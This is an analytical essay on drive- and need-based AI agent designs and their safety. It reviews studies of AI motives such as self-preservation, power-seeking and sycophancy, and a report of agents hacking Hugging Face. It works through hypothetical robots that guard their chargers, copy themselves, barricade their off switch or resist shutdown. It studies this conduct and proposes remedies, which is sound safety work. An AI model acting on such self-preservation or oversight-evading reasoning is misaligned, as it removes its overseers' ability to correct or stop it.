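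In the wider design, the id would keep a prioritized set of current pursuits, and the language model would turn them into plans. The results would change the id's priorities, which would persist from one task to the next. Trusted sources of information, limits on the agent's authority and hard constraints would surround the whole system. Shkolnikov tested none of this, so his experiment does not show that an id can work with a language model or that the surrounding limits would hold.

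The experiment demonstrates two of the nine risks he lists: an unintended strategy and a change of behaviour during operation. He thinks the mechanism also implies a third, that adaptation can favour breaking a constraint if doing so helps a behaviour persist. For example, if a household robot keeps any routine that its owner doesn't cancel, a routine that hides spills under the rug might last longer than one that reports them.

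### Whether a stored need steers the model

Suppose the household robot's prompt contains the line "charge: 20 out of 100". The language model might send the robot to the dock, or it might remark that it is tired and leave the robot mopping. In the second case, the stored need affects only what the model says. A language model can also complain of tiredness when there is no stored need, because people often do so in the text it learned from.

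To distinguish these cases, a tester could save the agent at one moment, with its conversation, memories and available actions, and make copies that differ only in their stored charge. She would have to run each copy many times, because the model's output varies between runs. She would then compare the copies' actions separately from their text.

Suppose the robot goes to the dock in 10 of 100 runs when its charge is 80. If it goes in 75 of 100 runs when its charge is 20, the variable affects what the robot does. If it goes in only 12 of those runs but mentions its low battery in 80 of them, the variable mainly affects what it says. Testing several charge levels would also show whether the effect grows steadily as the charge falls, as an urge should, or appears only when the charge is described with a word such as "critical".

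The saved text must not reveal the old value. If the robot has just said that it is fully charged, the model may rely on that statement instead of the new number. A tester could also create this conflict deliberately to see whether the text or the number has more influence. Another test could replace the label "charge" with a meaningless name. If the effect disappeared, the number had probably worked by leading the model to follow the usual pattern of stories about low batteries. The need would still have influenced the robot's behavior, but the model's training would have determined how.

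When code chooses the goal before calling the model, as in Sun's proposal and Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture, a designer can calculate how a change in a need affects that choice. The test would then show whether the model carries out that choice.

Some existing experiments come close to this test. The PSYA comparison adds or removes whole modules, but the agents live through different days, so a change in behavior could come from different events. Shkolnikov tested individual inputs. When he removed the food signal in the world with an outdated estimate, the controllers did much worse, which shows that the signal was steering them, but not that a stored need would steer a language model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, used a similar method on language models. They took dilemmas that a model answered consistently,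 added a threat to the model's survival, and counted how often the answer changed. The threat was part of the text rather than a stored variable, but the same method could test a stored need.

### Motives that nobody designed

Huang and colleagues studied motives that language models may already have without an added motivational system. Their framework divides the risk of losing control of an AI into misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. It uses 29 tasks to test 13 aspects of this risk. Five of the aspects are motives, and each has one task that tests it openly and another that tests it through a situation or choice.

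| Motive | Open test | Indirect test |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Asking a question when a request is ambiguous | Exploring the unknown at a cost to safety |
| Self-preservation | Refusing to continue a mission that endangers the model | Changing a stable answer after a threat to the model's survival |
| Power-seeking | Preferring power when no task requires it | Including resources or power in plans for a task |
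| Pro-AI bias | Choosing an AI over an equally competent person | Preferring AI-written text when the author is hidden |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | Endorsing biased reasoning or harmful conduct |

For example, a model might always advise an engineer to report a software fault. To test indirectly for self-preservation, a tester would add that reporting the fault will lead to the model's deletion. If the advice changes, the threat probably caused the change, because the earlier answers were consistent. To check that the motive was specifically self-preservation, the tester could also threaten something unrelated to the model's survival, such as the engineer's bonus, and see whether the advice changes as often.

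All ten motive tasks use questions and answers, so a "choice" is what a model writes it would do. Huang and colleagues average the two tasks for each motive, so a model that scored 0.1 on the open test and 0.7 on the indirect one would get 0.4, the same as a model that scored 0.4 on both. An overseer would have more reason to worry about the first model, because its open answers would not reveal how it behaves in a realistic situation.

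Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. Sycophancy and pro-AI bias were the strongest motives, with many models scoring around 0.5 or higher. Curiosity was generally weaker, while self-preservation and power-seeking fell in between and varied considerably across models. Extended reasoning raised the average motive score by 18% to 33% in those three models.

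Some of these scores are hard to interpret as signs of danger. A model gets a higher curiosity score for asking what an ambiguous request means, which a good assistant should often do. In the open test of pro-AI bias, the AI and the person are equally competent, so if those are the only options, a model with no preference would choose the AI half the time and score 0.5.

Huang and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training on human approval, and pro-AI bias to the growing amount of AI-written or AI-favouring text in training data. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing finished models cannot separate these causes from other differences in training.

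The researchers multiply the scores for motives, capabilities and evasion to get an overall risk score. Across the 13 models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with failures in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant that the agent did something dangerous and the monitor didn't notice. This supports the combined score but doesn't show how well the motive scores would predict failures on their own. Some of the simulations also gave the agent a motive. In one, the prompt told the agent to hide a copy of malicious code before deleting the original, so an agent that did this may only have been following instructions.

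Changing a model's motives gives stronger evidence about them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 1,000 examples for each of its three strongest motives (self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy). Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with almost no loss of general ability. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but harmed its general abilities more. Developers can therefore reduce dangerous behaviour by targeting particular motives, even ones nobody deliberately gave the model. The training may also have worked by making the model more cautious in general.

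Investigators explaining a real incident have no list of the system's needs to consult. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to find out which "motives" lie behind serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written and done.

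## What an overseer can predict and change in each design

Most designs for human-like agents would give an overseer more ways to predict and change an agent's behavior than the investigators at OpenAI had. The rows on swarm relaxation and brain-like AGI in this table describe proposals.

| Design | Where goals come from | Can they be satisfied? | What learning can alter | What an overseer can read | What an overseer can set |
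|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | A person gives the task, and the agent adds subgoals | Yes | Rules and the utilities of operators | Goals, preferences and rules | The task, facts and rules |
| MicroPsi | Built-in needs, plus learned ways to meet them | Yes, until the need returns | What satisfies a need, and expected success | Needs, urges, modulators and the current motive | Needs, targets and weights |
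| CLARION | Drives, which jointly support one goal | Mostly, at a moderate level | Derived drives, habits, and which goals serve which drives | Drive strengths, the goal and explicit rules | Gains, baselines and goals |
| LIDA | Feelings attached to percepts and memories | Depends on the feeling | Which things carry which feelings | The broadcast and the feelings in it | Individual feelings, if she can find them |
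| MetaMo | Needs and two overgoals | The needs can | Preferred acts and, slowly, goals | Needs, modulators and the chosen act | Weights, overgoals and the speed of change |
| Swarm relaxation | Many weak constraints that settle together | Only as a compromise | Many of the constraints | Little, element by element | Constraints, but no single decisive goal |
| Brain-like AGI | Learning from innate reward | Depends on the reward function | Concepts, values and plans | The reward function and parts of the learned model | The reward function and the training |
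| Language model agent | The prompt and tendencies from training | The task can | Tendencies in training, memories in use | The prompt, written reasoning and actions | The prompt, the harness and further training |

In Soar and in a language model agent, a person can write the goal directly. In most of the other designs, a person would have to change whatever produces the goals to have a lasting effect. If the owner of a CLARION robot deleted its goal of asking her for help, its drives could produce that goal again a minute later.

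In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask similar questions about AI systems in general, including whether anyone can identify a system's goals and who can change them. They also consider how long a system runs without a reset, because a longer run gives it more time to drift from its specification. An owner could restore the household robot to an earlier copy every month, whatever its design, but it would forget what it had learned about her since that copy was made.

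### Whether satisfiable needs make an agent safer

A MicroPsi robot with a full battery has no urge to charge, while a maximiser can always use more of whatever it values. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that this makes homeostatic agents safer. He suggests scoring each need by its squared distance from a target, so that too much is as bad as too little:

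score = −Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − target*ᵢ*)²

Here *x* is the current level of a need and *w* is its weight. Suppose the weights are equal, charge is 10 points below its target and contact with the owner is 2 points below. One more point of charge improves the score by 100 − 81 = 19, and one more point of contact improves it by 4 − 1 = 3. The robot therefore works on the need that is furthest below its target, and it can rest when both are on target.

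The design's weak point is that a robot whose charge is in range today can still gain by making it more certain that its charge will be in range tomorrow. Suppose each day with enough charge is worth 1 point, and the dock works on 99% of days. By guarding the dock, the robot could raise this to 99.9% and gain about 3.3 points a year.

A penalty for effort can remove this incentive. If guarding loses the robot 0.02 points a day, it gives up 7.3 points a year to gain 3.3. Competing needs reduce the incentive further. If a day of enough contact with its owner is worth 1 point, and guarding makes the robot miss that contact one day in twenty, it loses another 18 points a year. The next improvement, from 99.9% to 99.99%, would gain it only a third of a day per year.

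These figures assume that the robot recovers from a bad day by the next morning. If a single dock failure would disable it permanently, the robot can expect about 96 good days in the coming year at 99% and about 306 at 99.9%. Guarding the dock would then gain it over 200 points, far more than both costs. A satisfiable need limits how much the robot can gain in a day, but a robot that plans ahead can still stand to lose many days of gains.

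An agent that responds only to its present urges would not make this calculation. The 2019 version of MicroPsi does react to expected events, but it discounts distant ones. With a discount of 0.1 per minute, an event a day away has 1/145 of the effect of an immediate one. A robot with this discount would seldom fortify its dock, but it might also fail to charge before a power cut it knew was coming.

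### Handing the work to a copy

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay describes an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. The agent wouldn't build a fortress around the bin itself, but it could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Competing needs, such as hunger, wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could meet them while the copy built the fortress.

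The household robot has the same incentive. If it loses 1 point for making a copy to guard the dock, it gains 3.3 points a year and still spends its evenings with its owner.

Pihlakas replies that the copy has a downside for the original agent, because that agent is responsible for what the copy does and should care if the copy harms any of its other needs. If the copy barricaded the hall and the robot lost ten days of contact as a result, launching the copy would be a mistake by the robot's own standards. This is a good reply when the copy harms something the robot needs. If the barricade only inconvenienced the neighbours, the robot would have to care about them or fear being held to account for the reply to work. Pihlakas accepts that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

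A satisficer, in Simon's term, is an agent that accepts a result that is good enough. For example, a satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that if a satisficer can modify itself, turning into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains that a satisficer would accept anything a maximiser would choose, but a maximiser would not accept everything a satisficer might choose.

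The goal of making ten paperclips allows an agent to turn itself into a paperclip maximiser but does not require it, since the agent could also just make the ten. A homeostatic agent has a reason to refuse this change, because a paperclip maximiser would overshoot its target. It has less reason to refuse to become an agent that maximises its chance of staying within its target range.

### Experiments with homeostatic goals

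*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep needs in range when told to. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did every task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At each step the model chose how much to add to a level, which also changed at random. It received a small reward for each unit it added and a penalty of 10 for every point of deviation once the level was more than 10 points from its target. The prompt showed the levels and every reward separately.

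With one need, both models mostly succeeded, and they did nothing when the level was too high. With two independent needs, they often did well at first and then let one level rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished with a level 10,978 above its target of 100. In the second-to-last step, it added 325 more units for a reward of 325, even though the penalty was about 110,000.

In another task, the model had ten units to divide at each step between two goals, each with diminishing returns but no upper limit. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units at first but gave all ten to the first goal from step 11 onwards. By the last step, the ten units earned about 0.9 points there and would have earned 6.3 on the second goal. An explicit instruction to balance the goals improved results but did not prevent every failure.

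Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation. They suggest several possible causes, including that models tend to fall back on maximising and that they tend to imitate their own earlier actions. Imitation explains the worst run at least as well as maximising does. GPT-4o mini added 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps, and near the end it added 310, 315, 320 and 325. It may have been continuing a number sequence rather than trying to maximise anything. The models received their full history at every step, although the task did not require it. Showing them only the current levels would help separate the two causes.

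The study reports no overall failure rate and selected its examples to illustrate patterns. It also tested models that were old and small by 2026 standards, so we can't infer much from it about how often current models would fail.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) in a small grid world, along with GPT-4o mini. He trained each reinforcement learner for about a million steps in each of 100 trials and used three network designs per algorithm. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed rules that a programmer had written. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes, with ranges across the network designs:

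| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −91.6 to −90.7 | −92.4 to −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.8 | −184.4 to −182.1 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −184.6 to −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |

DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better, but no better than chance when too much was harmful. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, and its best score for food in range was −72.9. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task, so its scores are much less certain. Averages can also hide rare failures, since Pihlakas saw DQN agents in some experiments do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

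The written rules solved the task easily. This favours designs such as MicroPsi, in which a programmer builds in the mechanisms for regulating needs, over designs that have to learn moderation from rewards. But a rule for when to stop eating is simple in a grid world, and a need for human company would be much harder to regulate.

The experiments test whether agents can keep a need in range. None of these agents could guard its supplies, copy itself or resist a person, so the claim that agents with satisfiable needs are safer for people is still untested.

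### What a gauge marked "affiliation" shows

An overseer monitoring the variable with an alarm set at 20 points above the target would have caught GPT-4o mini's worst run by step 10. In a slower failure, which ended 227 points above the target, the same alarm would have sounded at step 48. Explicit variables are useful for catching failures early, as long as somebody watches them and can stop the agent.

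An alarm is less useful when the level looks right, because the level doesn't show how the robot is satisfying the need. Suppose a MicroPsi robot's gauge for affiliation reads 90 out of 100. The designer chose the need and its label, but the robot learned what satisfies it. The gauge would read 90 whether the robot's owner talks to it every evening, it has learned to flatter her, or it plays recordings of her voice while she is at work.

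The designer may also have defined the signals of acceptance too loosely. If a friendly tone of voice counts, a recording of one can raise the level without any friendship. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish the measure a system works by from what people ultimately want from it. The gauge shows only that measure, not whether the owner is getting what they want.

To learn what satisfies the robot's need for affiliation, an overseer would need to know its learned links as well as its levels. She could record what happened just before each rise. If 60 of 100 rises followed a conversation and 40 followed a recording, this would suggest that recordings can substitute for conversation, which the gauge alone would not show. She could then delete the recordings and see whether the robot sought out its owner or looked for another substitute. She could read the links directly in a small Psi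 agent, but if the agent recognised situations with a large neural network, she would have to infer them from tests like this one and repeat the tests as it learned.

A fair measure of readability would be how much the variables improve an overseer's predictions. She could forecast the robot's next action with and without the gauges, first in its usual home and then in a new one. The gauges might help a lot in the usual home, where she knows what the robot does when it is lonely, but much less in the new home, where it could satisfy the same need in ways she had never seen. The same test would apply to CLARION's drives and the labelled feelings in MetaMo-based agents. MetaMo's contraction condition could not replace this test, because it limits how far motivational states diverge and doesn't determine what their labels refer to.

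### Judging an agent as people judge one another

*Bounded Alignment*, a position paper by the engineer Ali Minai, argues that nobody should expect to predict an autonomous general agent completely. A robot waiter or nursing home attendant would constantly meet situations its designers had not foreseen, so it would need to form its own subgoals, improvise, and keep learning throughout its life. The same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and do harm. Its behaviour would also depend on an environment full of other agents, and its values could change with experience, so factory tests could not guarantee what it would do later.

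Minai concludes that designers have to trade some obedience and transparency for usefulness. He proposes aiming for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. People already accept roughly this from well-behaved adults and trained animals.

The argument is convincing about complete prediction, but an overseer often doesn't need that much. She may not know which room the household robot will clean next and still know that it cannot open the locked medicine cabinet. Minai considers kill switches counterproductive and futile because he expects millions or billions of independent agents out in the world. That forecast about how people will deploy AGI doesn't apply to an agent that runs only in a data centre whose staff can cut the power.

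A machine that "almost always" behaves acceptably can also produce many unacceptable actions if people copy it. If one action in 10,000 is unacceptable and a robot performs 1,000 actions a day, its owner will see a bad one about every ten days. A million such robots would produce 100,000 a day. A dog's bad behavior is usually limited to that dog, but copies of a robot could share a flaw, so many of them could fail in the same situation at once.

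Minai would meet his standard by making agents more like animals in their architecture and drives, so that people and agents could understand each other's motives. He would also teach them values in stages from the beginning, as owners house-train a puppy before it can do more complicated things. He compares the current practice of training a powerful model and then correcting it to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He reports no experiment, and admits that even deeply learned values could fail under stress.

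The strongest reply is that people of roughly equal power restrain one another, and owners can restrain a dog, but there might be no one who can restrain a superintelligence. Byrnes's pessimist makes the same argument. *Bounded Alignment* nearly concedes this when it compares people facing much more intelligent agents to chimpanzees trying to constrain human attitudes.

Other AIs might preserve the balance of power. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews about AI. In one interview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicts that advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulation by other AIs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human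 extinction as unacceptable, but they differ mainly over how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

In LeCun's picture, AIs would be roughly equal to one another. People would benefit only if enough of them were reliably on people's side, so the assistants would have to meet a higher standard than the agents they guard against.

### Shutdown and the need to survive

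Minai counts self-preservation among the basic drives of any generally intelligent agent and expects other drives, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance, to grow out of it. An agent without this drive may still acquire a reason to survive, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Self-preservation that is built in requires a different remedy from self-preservation that the agent acquires.

If a robot has a built-in need to stay on, its designer can find that need, read its weight and reduce it. Suppose the robot values staying on at 30 points and has one chore left, worth 5, when its owner reaches for the switch. Resisting carries a penalty of 10 points and has a 50% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.5 × 35 − 10 = 7.5, and the robot resists. If the designer lowers the value of staying on to 10, the expected value becomes 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, and the robot lets itself be switched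 off.

A second robot has no built-in need to survive. With one chore left, resisting is worth 0.5 × 5 − 10 = −7.5 points, so it lets its designer switch it off. If it expects a year of chores at 5 points a day, resisting is worth over 900 points. With no survival weight to lower, the designer would have to shorten the robot's plans, make obedience worth more than the chores, or change how the robot values the future.

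MicroPsi's needs include physical integrity but not survival, so pressing the off switch, which causes no injury, creates no urge by itself. A MicroPsi robot could still learn to avoid the switch. If its battery drains and its need for contact with people grows while it is off, it wakes in a worse state each time and may come to associate its owner's reaching hand with displeasure. This prediction follows from Psi's learning rule, but no one has reported it happening. A designer could reduce the risk by charging the robot while it is off and freezing its other needs until it wakes.

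Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept interruption because an agent whose needs are met has little reason to prevent a change of task. But interruption matters more when needs are unmet, and a robot that is low on charge still has a reason to ignore its owner. He suggests giving agents additional needs to be agreeable and to avoid harming operators, and slowing them down gradually rather than stopping them at once. He also plans to test whether agents accept changes to their goals.

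Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the incentive by training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how long it is likely to run.

Suppose a robot can start cleaning now or first barricade its off switch, in which case it loses 2 points of cleaning. The barricade raises its chance of running for a year from 10% to 90%. If it doesn't run for the year, its owner switches it off tonight.

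| | Off tonight | Runs for a year | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean now | 5 | 1,825 | 187 |
| Barricade first | 3 | 1,823 | 1,641 |

An ordinary maximiser builds the barricade. Thornley's agent cleans instead, because it ignores how likely it is to run for a day or a year, and cleaning now is better by 2 points in either case. The proof assumes the agent already has these preferences. Training would still have to produce them and preserve them as the agent learned.

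A built-in need to stay switched on would conflict with this proposal, because an agent with that need would prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Minai would object that an agent with no concern for its own survival could not cope in a dangerous world. A designer might partly answer that objection by giving a robot a narrower need to keep its body undamaged. The robot would then have a reason to avoid the top of the stairs, but the need itself would not give it a reason to stop its owner from switching it off.
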